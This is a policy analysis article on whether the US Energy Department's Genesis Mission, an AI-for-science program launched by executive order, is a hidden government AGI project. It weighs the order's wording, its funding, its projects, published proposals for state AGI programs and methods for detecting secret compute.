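# Is the Genesis Mission a Disguised State AGI Program?

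## What is the Genesis Mission?

The Genesis Mission is a United States government program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, and the Department of Energy carries it out. Besides energy policy, the department oversees 17 national laboratories, several of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the laboratories and factories that develop and produce the country's nuclear weapons.

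The order, which the Federal Register published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), defines the program as "a national effort to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". It contains no numerical goal, but the Energy Department set a goal the same day of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade (*Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025).

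Two officials lead the program. The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, is responsible for implementing it inside the department, including setting priorities and bringing the department's resources together on one secure system. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and brings in other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal research. The order also allows the Secretary to delegate daily operations to a senior political appointee. That person is Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, whom the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) page lists as the department's director for the mission. Gil is also the official who usually explains the program in public.

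### The Platform

Most of the order concerns a thing to be built, the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform from here on). Section 3(a) lists six components:

1. Computing power: the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services, with enough capacity to train large AI models, run simulations and operate finished models.
2. AI frameworks, including AI agents. An agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself. These agents would search through possible designs, judge the results of experiments and take over routine work.
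3. Computational tools, meaning software that predicts how a material, a molecule or a machine will behave and looks for a better design.
4. Foundation models for particular scientific fields. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks; a scientific one learns from the data of a field such as plasma physics or genomics.
5. Secure access to data: federal collections, companies' proprietary data, open scientific data, and synthetic data that the department's own computers generate.
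6. Tools for experiments and production, such as robotic laboratories in which AI chooses the next experiment and machines perform it.

The components are supposed to work as a loop. For example, a model proposes a new alloy, a robotic laboratory makes and tests it, and the result is added to the model's training data. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, a White House fact sheet on the order, calls this system a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform."

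So far, researchers have a more modest system. The department first showed the Platform to an audience at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026. FedScoop reported in *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) that users sign in once, pick an AI model from a menu, generate an access key and start work, with no separate purchase. They can also use national laboratory datasets and simulation agents through the same system, and connect their own tools. Getting every laboratory, university and company onto a single sign-on took months of technical and administrative work.

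### The deadlines

The order came with a timetable. Counted from 24 November 2025, it runs as follows.

| Deadline | Task | Public outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | The Secretary sends the science adviser at least 20 scientific challenges | The department published 26 on 12 February |
| 30 days after that submission | The science adviser coordinates a longer list with other agencies | The White House announced the additions in July |
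| 90 days (22 February) | The Secretary identifies the computing, storage and networks available | The order does not require publication |
| 120 days (24 March) | The Secretary picks the first data and models and plans how to add outside datasets | The order does not require publication |
| 240 days (22 July) | The Secretary reviews robotic laboratories and production sites | The order does not require publication |
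| 270 days (21 August) | The Secretary seeks to demonstrate the Platform on at least one challenge | Video demonstration on 22 July |
| One year (24 November 2026), then yearly | The Secretary reports to the president | The department published a fact sheet that day |

The first list may well have been on time. The order required the Secretary to submit it to the science adviser, not to publish it, and the adviser's review could account for the 20 days between the deadline and publication. The longer list was late. Even if the Secretary didn't submit the first list until the day it was published, the additions were due by mid-March, and they came four months after that.

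The department met the 270-day deadline with a month to spare, but its demonstration was thin. After what FedScoop called "several delays and false starts", the audience watched a pre-recorded video, and some attendees felt let down. The order had set a low bar ("seek to demonstrate"), and FedScoop did not identify a scientific challenge that the video worked through. Outsiders cannot tell from the order's text alone whether the tasks due at 90, 120 and 240 days were completed, because the results can stay inside the government. The yearly report can also stay inside the government, since it goes to the president through the science adviser and the White House budget office.

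### Challenges and projects

The challenges are the program's list of problems, and the order required them to span six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (Department of Energy, 2026) gives examples, including AI tools that would let grid planners and operators make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and a searchable archive of eight decades of nuclear research.

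The Department of Energy's full list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, describes what AI could contribute to solving each problem and why the department is the right body to try. The nuclear cleanup entry is typical. The department has about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive tank waste to treat and an estimated $540 billion cleanup liability. The department proposes to train a foundation model on more than 30 years of operating data from its waste-processing plants, so that engineers can predict how a process that works in a laboratory will behave at full scale.

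Gil has given a rule of thumb for choosing which problems suit this treatment. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the American Institute of Physics, describes a talk at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which he looked for problems with "good data scaling laws", where a model keeps improving as its developers enlarge it and train it on more data. Teams that find this pattern should get more computing, data and experts. Other problems lack the data or need AI methods that do not exist yet.

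In July the program expanded beyond the Energy Department when more than 15 agencies joined, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The department now counts 20. The list of challenges grew from 26 to 33. The new catalogue, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, lists four on health, five on industry, seven on energy and infrastructure, eight on basic science, and nine on "emerging threats". The health challenges, on chronic disease, drug discovery, childhood cancer and veterans' care, had no counterpart on the first list. The threats category includes designing weapon components faster. No title on either list describes building a general AI as the goal. The closest is probably "Securing U.S. Leadership in Data Centers".

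The Department of Energy funds work on the challenges through competitions. A call in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and on 22 July the department chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Most of the projects are in Phase I, which has smaller teams and shorter timelines than Phase II.

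On 8 October the department added 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the completed first-year cohort as 297, although the two batches add up to 296. Since 29 September 2026 federal agencies have been under instructions to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for AI of any kind, so the term in the title does not by itself indicate work on superintelligence. The "SI models" in the October announcement include models of RNA structure.

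Two projects illustrate the mission's work, and both use AI as a method for developing something else. Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads with 31 partners, uses AI agents to coordinate the engineering, licensing, manufacturing and construction of nuclear reactors. The Department of Energy says the goal is to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster. In BIND, a Phase I biochemistry project under Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, researchers want a model to learn why a protein binds one metal but not a similar one. They would then design proteins that extract rare earth elements from a mixture, test them in the lab and feed the results into the next round of designs.

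### Gil's account after one year

Most of the interviews Gil gave around the anniversary in November 2026 touched on funding. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Gil as satisfied with the program's progress but not with its resources: "there's no doubt we're limited." Gil called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". Congress had not yet passed a budget for the program's second year. Gil said in June that for the work to outlast political changes, lawmakers would have to write the mission into law with bipartisan support (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). The mission currently rests on an executive order, which a later president can revoke.

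Gil was asking Congress for money at the time, so he had reason to stress both achievements and needs. Still, an official trying to hide the size of an effort would be unlikely to spend months telling legislators it is too small.

Some reports had accused Gil's office of taking money from other research to pay for Genesis. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected the accusation and described the long-term aim as an "Internet of Science". According to EconoTimes's summary of an Nvidia blog post, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), Gil said the national laboratories would adapt existing AI models with their own data and specialist knowledge rather than try to build leading models independently.

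The department's own review, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), opens with 297 projects, 369 institutions, 33 challenges and a first new supercomputer. These measures of activity show that the program exists and is growing, but they can't show whether American science has become more productive, and one year is too short to tell.

### Why some readers suspect something else

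Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A model that predicts protein structures better than any biologist is not AGI if it can do nothing else. The companies closest to building AGI are frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general models. No government has announced that it is building AGI itself. The suspicion about the Genesis Mission is that the United States has begun building AGI without announcing it, under the more respectable name of "AI for science".

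The president opens the order by calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb and from which the Energy Department and its laboratories grew. A reader who knows that history may reasonably ask what the Genesis Mission's equivalent of the bomb is.

In December 2025 the department signed initial agreements with 24 firms, and *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft among them. A government that wanted AGI would want these firms, and they are already working with its laboratories. The wider consortium grew from about 40 organizations in July 2026 to about 70 in November, and industry has committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support.

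The program also has a security mission. The Platform has "Security" in its name, the order includes "national security sites" alongside universities and businesses, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, leads some of the challenges. Some of this work is subject to classification rules, so outsiders can read the challenges' titles but cannot inspect everything the department does under them.

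## What would mark a program as a state attempt to build AGI?

A comparison with the Manhattan Project, agreements with AI companies and some classified work would fit a secret AGI program, but they would also fit an ambitious science program at a department that maintains nuclear weapons. Telling the two apart requires a description of what a government AGI program would contain. Several people have published one because they wanted or expected such a program, and they had no reason to hide what it would involve.

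### Open proposals and one forecast

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made the most prominent request for a state AGI program a year before the Genesis Mission. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

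The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The second requirement is much stronger, because a system could match people at everything without being better than every specialist. Many writers would call a system that surpasses every specialist superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields). The Commission was therefore asking for more than AGI in the usual sense.

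The US-China commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding, for deals with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top priority in the system that lets the government have its orders filled first. A chip maker would then have to serve the project before its commercial customers. The commissioners named no sum and did not describe how the program would run. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commissioners had left this to the executive branch.

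Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had been more specific five months earlier. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading AI companies merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Intelligence agencies help protect the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy. The government reserves the military uses for itself, and companies develop civilian ones later. Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture, and did not think literal nationalization was necessary.

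Aschenbrenner said he was describing what will happen, though he spends most of the chapter arguing that it should. He also has money at stake as an AI investor, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that AGI may be near and of great military importance, but disputes that a government takeover must follow. Even if the forecast is wrong, it is useful for a test because it lists what someone who takes a government AGI project seriously thinks the project would need.

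Not everyone considers secrecy a mark of a state AGI program. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) also called for a national program, but wanted it to be open and civilian, like the Apollo moon program. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argued that secret military development would destroy public trust, much as the association with weapons had hurt nuclear power. They also argued that it would draw the United States into a contest to build power plants and data centers fastest, which China might win. They rejected the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" because they expected it to be useful in countless fields, giving the advantage to the country that applied it most widely.

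The proposed Apollo-style AGI program would fund safety work, a national data infrastructure, a rapid expansion of energy production, and research into alternatives to today's model designs. Data and energy are also large parts of the Genesis Mission, so such a program would be hard to recognize by its components. A reader would have to look at its goal and the models it trained.

### Seven marks

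These documents, and later studies that build on them, yield seven things an outsider could look for.

1. A goal of general capability. It could be public, as in the Commission's recommendation, or appear only in internal documents. The label matters less than the system it describes, as the US Department of Energy's "SI models" of RNA show.
2. Training of general models at the frontier. The government orders or pays for a model meant to match or beat the best general models of the frontier AI companies. A model of plasma physics doesn't count, and neither does a subscription to an existing chatbot.
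3. Money on a matching scale. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put this at $122 billion to $244 billion a year, if the country spent the same share of its economy as on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks.
4. A single command. One office decides what to train and when, and the companies involved have to comply.
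5. State control of company staff, chips and model weights. This could stop well short of nationalization. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defense, would let a president take over so much of the chip supply that no one else could train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether that would work without Congress or the courts. The effect of pooling chips could be large: Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the biggest project four to five times as much computing power, even with no new chips.
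6. Secrecy about the work, with vetted staff and isolated buildings.
7. Planned strategic use. Officials prepare to use a general system for military advantage, or to stop other countries from building one.

Command and control need a threshold, because governments supervise many projects they do not run. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* uses a strict one. It counts a project as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the final model. A project would fail this test if the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the company finished the model and kept it. A law that made companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model would not make their projects government-led either, because the government would not have directed the training.

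Anderson-Samways and Delaney also asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts how likely a government-led project is to build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone builds it in the United States by 2035. The average estimate was 34%, with a very wide range of uncertainty (11% to 61%). We can't infer from this forecast whether the Genesis Mission is that project, but the details help with where to look. The participants thought a consortium under government leadership was the most likely form, at 14%, and gave only 4% to a government laboratory building the system itself. They also thought a civilian department such as Energy was slightly more likely to be in charge than the military or the intelligence agencies. The Energy Department's leadership of the Genesis Mission is therefore no evidence against an AGI purpose, and the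 department's dealings with companies deserve at least as much attention as its own laboratories.

### Four readings

The same facts about the Genesis Mission can support four different accounts of what it is.

- A disguised AGI program: the government is trying to build AGI, directs the work, intends to control the result, and hides this behind scientific projects.
- An open race project: the government is trying to make AI itself more powerful before a rival does, and admits it. The Commission's program and Chessen and Martell's would both belong here.
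- An applied science program with race rhetoric: researchers use AI on scientific and engineering problems, and officials talk about a race because it brings attention and money.
- A convertible base: the program does applied science now, but its computers, contracts and security arrangements would let a later government switch to AGI quickly.

An applied science program can also be a convertible base, because the first term describes its current work and the second describes what its equipment and legal powers would allow. A disguised AGI program is neither, because by definition its work on AGI has already begun.

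### How much each mark is worth

A feature of a program is evidence that the state is trying to build AGI only if it would be more likely in such an attempt than in other kinds of program. Talk of winning a race doesn't meet this test, because people use it to promote very different programs. The Commission used it to argue for a Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell warned against a militarized race, but they also presented their open program as essential to "America's global AI dominance". An official seeking money from Congress for a pure science program would have good reason to use the same language.

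Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the Genesis Mission is a disguised state AGI program. The reader thinks race talk is 95% likely if it is and 90% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, hearing such talk should raise the estimate to about 10.5%. If the reader instead learns of a hidden training run for a general frontier model, and thinks this news had a 50% chance of emerging if the program is disguised and a 1% chance otherwise, the estimate should rise from 10% to about 85%.

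The table applies the same reasoning to each mark. The weights are judgments, and a reader could reasonably shift some of them a step.

| Mark | Which readings predict it | How far finding it should move a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of general capability | Open race project, in public; disguised program, in internal documents only | An internal document is close to proof of disguise; a public announcement points to an open project |
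| Training of general frontier models | Disguised program and open race project | Far toward these two; hiding the training then favors disguise |
| Money on a matching scale | Disguised program and open race project | Far, if it pays for general models; less if it pays for buildings and machines that a convertible base would also need |
| Single command | All four predict a director; disguised program and open race project predict authority over training | Hardly at all for a director; far for power to start and stop training |
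| State control of staff, chips and weights | Disguised program, and some open race projects; a convertible base may have unused powers | Far if officials use the powers, a little if the powers exist only on paper |
| Secrecy | All four, because the department does weapons work | Little, unless it covers the training of general models |
| Planned strategic use | Disguised program and open race project; all four allow military use of specialized tools | Moderately, and far if the plans depend on a general system |

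An openly declared AGI goal would establish that the government wants AGI, but it would also be evidence against the program being disguised. The Commission, for example, made its proposal openly.

Missing marks are also evidence, but they count more against some readings than others. A small public budget is strong evidence against an open race project on the scale the Commission had in mind, because its supporters would have to ask for the money in public. It is weaker evidence against a disguised program, whose organizers would try to hide the spending. But if a reader counts both talk of AGI and silence about it as evidence of a disguised program, no finding could count against the theory. The theory needs a prediction that could fail, and the best candidate is that hiding the program would leave traces.

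### What "disguised" adds

A disguised program needs nearly everything an open one does, and its organizers must also hide it, which gets harder as the program grows. Berg and Ho calculated that a national project could gather computing power equal to 27 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average.

Most published work on detecting secret AI projects is about how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists signs that one country can look for without the other's permission, including unusual energy use, hardware imports and financial transactions. Outsiders who suspect the American government of running a secret project could use the same signs, but they would lack some of the tools that a treaty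 provides.

Electricity use is the easiest trace to see. Chips turn almost all the power they use into heat, so a big data center needs big cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how analysts find chillers in satellite images, compare them with building permits and estimate a site's capacity within fairly narrow margins. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* borrows a method from anti-money-laundering work. Investigators would combine individually weak signals such as grid requests, water use and job advertisements.

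Chip purchases may be a more reliable sign. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden sites, because few companies make advanced chips and many small data centers can work together on one training run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But those inspectors would have the sellers' customer records and the cooperation of both governments. A journalist investigating Washington has neither, but can read the chip makers' published accounts, where purchases worth $100 billion a year would be very hard to miss, even if the government bought through other companies.

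A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that China, with a year's preparation before a treaty, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly an eighteenth of what Berg and Ho's project would use. The comparison is rough because the two figures rest on different assumptions and dates, but it suggests that a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project is unlikely to stay secret, but a much smaller one might.

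Hiring would also leave traces. If several hundred of the best-known AI researchers left their companies for a secure site, as Aschenbrenner imagined, their colleagues would notice. Clearing them would take time. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that standard government background checks can take months or years, and that an AGI project would need stricter ones. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a national project, gives a similar warning about hardware. Foreign-made components could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage, and moving their production to the United States would take years. A government that took AGI security this seriously would have to begin visible industrial changes early.

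Budgets are a less reliable sign. Congress approves secret spending as well as public spending, and Aschenbrenner notes that it did not know about the Manhattan Project. But the project he describes would cost trillions, so he concludes that Congress would have to be involved.

A single training run is much easier to hide than a large program. Berg and Ho's hypothetical run would be about 500 times bigger than the largest run known in mid-2025, so scaling down in proportion, about 54,000 H100s could have matched the latter in 100 days. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 54,000 would draw about 70. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that its survey can miss sites below 100 megawatts, so one hidden run is possible. But staying at the frontier would require many experiments besides the final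 run, and a program doing that would probably outgrow such a site.

The suspicion about the Genesis Mission is also mostly about a hidden purpose, since the locations of the national laboratories are public. Officials could disguise AGI training as science and run it on publicly known computers or on a company's machines. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that it might look suspicious if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The same claim would be less suspicious from the Energy Department, because huge simulations are part of its normal work. Large amounts of computing time that led to no published science would be stronger evidence, but classified weapons research would produce the same pattern.

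The remaining source of evidence is the people who do the work. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective against many kinds of violation, including false claims about models and how developers build them. If a job listed in public records as a plasma simulation were really training a general model, the engineers running it would know, and so would the people who assigned them the machines.

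## What do the program's own words prove?

The order and the department's announcements and web pages are public, and they contain the language that makes the Genesis Mission look suspicious: a comparison with the Manhattan Project, talk of a race, and several uses of the word "superintelligence".

### The Manhattan Project sentence

The order's Federal Register text mentions the Manhattan Project once, in its opening paragraph, where the president calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to it. The sentence makes no comparison of secrecy, military command or a single decisive product, though readers who know the history may assume those similarities too. The US-China commission, by contrast, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

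The rest of the sentence explains the choice of example. The Manhattan Project was "instrumental to our victory in World War II", and the Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of it. Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium for it, both began as part of the project. Officials looking for a grand precedent for an Energy Department program would probably have picked this one whatever the program's purpose. The wording can't show whether Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project in funding and command.

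Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been making the comparison for nine months by then. On 24 February 2025, he began a tour of the national laboratories at Los Alamos, where he told reporters in front of J. Robert Oppenheimer's wartime house that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" and that "it's critical that we win this race as well", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *U.S. Energy Secretary Wright makes first visit to Los Alamos National Lab* (2025). In a statement about the same trip, the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization*, he called AI "the next race" after the atomic bomb. Four days after the Los Alamos visit, he said at Oak Ridge that "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project", according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025).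 In July he posted on X that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported.

Wright applied the comparison to something different on each occasion. At Los Alamos he applied it to AI itself. At Oak Ridge he applied it to a national push in which energy had to come first, and WPLN reported that he was there to promote nuclear power, mainly as a supply for AI. In July he applied it to the race, on the day Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centers and energy. None of these remarks described the Genesis Mission, which the president had not yet launched. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* presents Wright's point as a comparison of urgency, which is also one of the two things the order compares.

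Wright's remarks still support the suspicion better than the order's sentence does. He told the reporters at Los Alamos that AI would matter in defense, economics and science, a range that fits general AI better than it fits a set of scientific models. At Oak Ridge, he appeared with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, at an event where more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories spent a day trying research problems on frontier AI models, evaluating the answers and helping to improve future systems. Someone looking for the beginning of a joint project between the state and the AI companies could reasonably start with that day.

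But the department advertised the event with a press conference and a press release. Wright comes across as an official who wants the United States to win an AI race and says so openly, which would be odd if he were preparing a disguise. His attitude fits either an open race project or an applied science program run by someone who likes the race metaphor.

Gizmodo's *The 'Genesis Mission'* quotes Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, calling the program "the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program", which is a claim about size. In the Department of Energy launch announcement, Wright cited both the Manhattan Project and Apollo as occasions when the country's "brightest minds and industries" answered a call. In the debate over AGI programs, these names stand for opposite designs. Chessen and Martell, for example, proposed an open, civilian Apollo program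 as the alternative to a secret, military Manhattan Project. By naming both, Wright was probably saying that the program is big and important, not choosing between designs.

### The race language

The passages that best support the race reading come before and after the Manhattan Project sentence. The order opens with the claim that the country is in a "race for global technology dominance in the development of artificial intelligence", and the president adds that he has acted "to win that race". In the second paragraph, he says the program combines the national laboratories, companies, universities, data collections, production plants and national security sites "to achieve dramatic acceleration in AI development and ...".

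The important word in both places is "development." If the program were only going to apply existing AI to science, "utilization" would have been enough. On a plain reading, the president wanted the Genesis Mission to make AI itself advance faster, in the context of a race. That is part of what defines an open race project, and a defender of the program can't dismiss it as something a suspicious reader made up.

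Earlier in the same paragraph of the order, the president is more specific about the AI he means. He describes using federal datasets to train "scientific foundation models" and to create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Training a scientific model, such as one of plasma physics, is a form of AI development. The agents are more ambiguous, because they could also automate research on AI, and no clause rules this out. AI is not among the order's six priority fields, which range from manufacturing to semiconductors, but the list is not exhaustive, so officials could add it.

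The race sentence also has a source outside the program. The order cites America's AI Action Plan, the administration's general AI strategy of July 2025. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, quotes that policy's goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the order, the plan recognizes a need to invest in "AI-enabled science". So the race is the administration's policy on AI as a whole, and this order covers the part about AI-enabled science. The same opening, which names no rival country, could have introduced an order on chip exports or power lines.

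### What the order tells officials to do

All the race language is in section 1, which states the order's purpose and assigns no tasks. Section 2(a), which creates the mission, defines it as an effort to accelerate "the application of AI" and no longer mentions "development". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) likewise describes a program that would use AI "to transform how scientific research is conducted".

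The tasks in the later sections fit this definition. The Secretary must provide "domain-specific foundation models". The science adviser must coordinate fellowships on applying AI to scientific fields. Other agencies must use the Platform for research on the listed challenges. None of these tasks requires a general model that competes with those of frontier AI companies.

The yearly report to the president is perhaps the most telling part, because it shows what he asked to know. Section 6 lists its contents:

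- the Platform's operational status and capabilities
- progress in connecting the national laboratories and other research partners
- how many people use the Platform, including student researchers
- research results, such as measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes
- the results of partnerships with companies
- any new powers or support that the Secretary needs

The president asked about publications and students. He didn't ask how the program's best model compares with the best models in China or at OpenAI, which someone running an AI race would want to know.

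A determined official could still change the program substantially without a new order. Section 3 calls for computers that can support "large-scale model training" and sets no upper limit on scale. The science adviser can issue guidance to keep the mission "aligned with national objectives", and the administration can revise the challenges every year to suit its priorities. This flexibility matters for the convertible base reading, but it is common in executive orders and is weak evidence of what anyone intends.

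The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" don't appear in the order. If the government were openly racing to build AGI, it would have every reason to use them, as the US-China commission did, so their absence is strong evidence against that reading. It is much weaker evidence on whether the program is applied science or a disguised AGI program, because the order would leave the terms out in either case.

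As an invented example, suppose a reader starts with a 60% chance that Genesis is an applied science program, 30% that it is an open AGI race and 10% that it is a disguised AGI program. The reader thinks the chance that an order would omit both terms is 95% for an applied program, 10% for an open race and 99% for a disguised program. After reading the order, the reader should put the chances at about 82% for the applied program, 4% for the open race and 14% for the disguised program. The disguised program gains four points, mainly because the open race is now much less likely. The applied program is still almost six times as likely as the disguised one, down slightly from exactly six times.

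### The Scientific Superintelligence Lab

The order doesn't mention superintelligence, but the Energy Department had used the word before the renaming. *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, a page the department's AI office published in 2025, gave the office's mission as establishing a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab". The page also mentions an "Office of Scientific Superintelligence" that would coordinate the work across the department. No presidential instruction accounts for the department's use of the term. Someone in the department chose it when "superintelligence" already had its usual technical meaning.

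The page lists four activities for the staff. They would collect and clean data from all 17 national laboratories, and change how experiments record their results so that the collection stays up to date. They would train open-source foundation models in fields where the department has unusual data. They would "explore the creation" of a self-driving (robotic) lab to produce new data. They would also work with leading AI companies, sharing data with them and co-writing research papers.

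Nothing in this plan requires a system that exceeds people in nearly all fields. The page's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The department says AlphaFold was made possible by its support for the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that began collecting data 50 years earlier, in 1971. AlphaFold does its one task far better than people can, but it can't do unrelated work such as writing a letter. If "scientific superintelligence" means more systems like AlphaFold, the term refers to specialized tools and overstates what they can do.

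The name fits an applied program more easily than the promise of open-source models fits a state AGI program. A government that intended to control a decisive general system would not plan to let anyone download it. The open models may have been only the public part of the work, but anyone who suspects this is no longer relying on the program's own words.

The staff list had four people on it. Ritankar Das, the department's chief technology officer for AI and previously the founder of a group of AI companies, led the lab's development. Jordan Wick had worked on self-driving cars at Waymo, and Jason Zhao had worked on applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at DeepMind. Daniel Price, an engineer and technology executive, was a senior adviser. Their credentials are serious, but a staff of four is a planning team. The page's contact section still read "The Office of Placeholder"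 and gave the address of the department's renewable energy office.

It is unclear what became of the lab, since neither the order nor the department's launch announcement mentions it. The lab's plans survived in some form: the Platform combines laboratory data, scientific foundation models and robotic experiments, and the order also calls for agreements with companies. Genesis may have absorbed the lab, or both may have drawn on ideas already popular in the department. Either way, the lab's plans closely match the public description of Genesis, so they are unlikely to be its secret purpose.

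### "Super Intelligence" by order

The department has used the term "Super Intelligence" constantly since the autumn of 2026 because of an executive order. On 29 September the president signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

The change began with the president's dislike of the word "artificial". Hendrix traces it to July 2025, when Trump said in a speech about the AI Action Plan, "I don't like the name artificial anything." In December 2025 he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he polled his followers on social media about "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, and three days later he announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc,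 2026) mentions another poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior". The president was choosing a brand, since a government naming a specific technical goal would not have considered "extreme intelligence" as a substitute.

The copy of the super intelligence order that Trump posted also carried the signatures of six technology executives, according to Stanciuc, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai. The order changes vocabulary and gives their companies no work to do, so the signatures don't make it the charter of a joint project, though it could look like one to a reader who knew only about the signatures.

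Lawyers who analyzed the order agree that it changes little. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, calls the immediate change "linguistic". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that SI covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, such as a spam filter. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording unless someone amends them.

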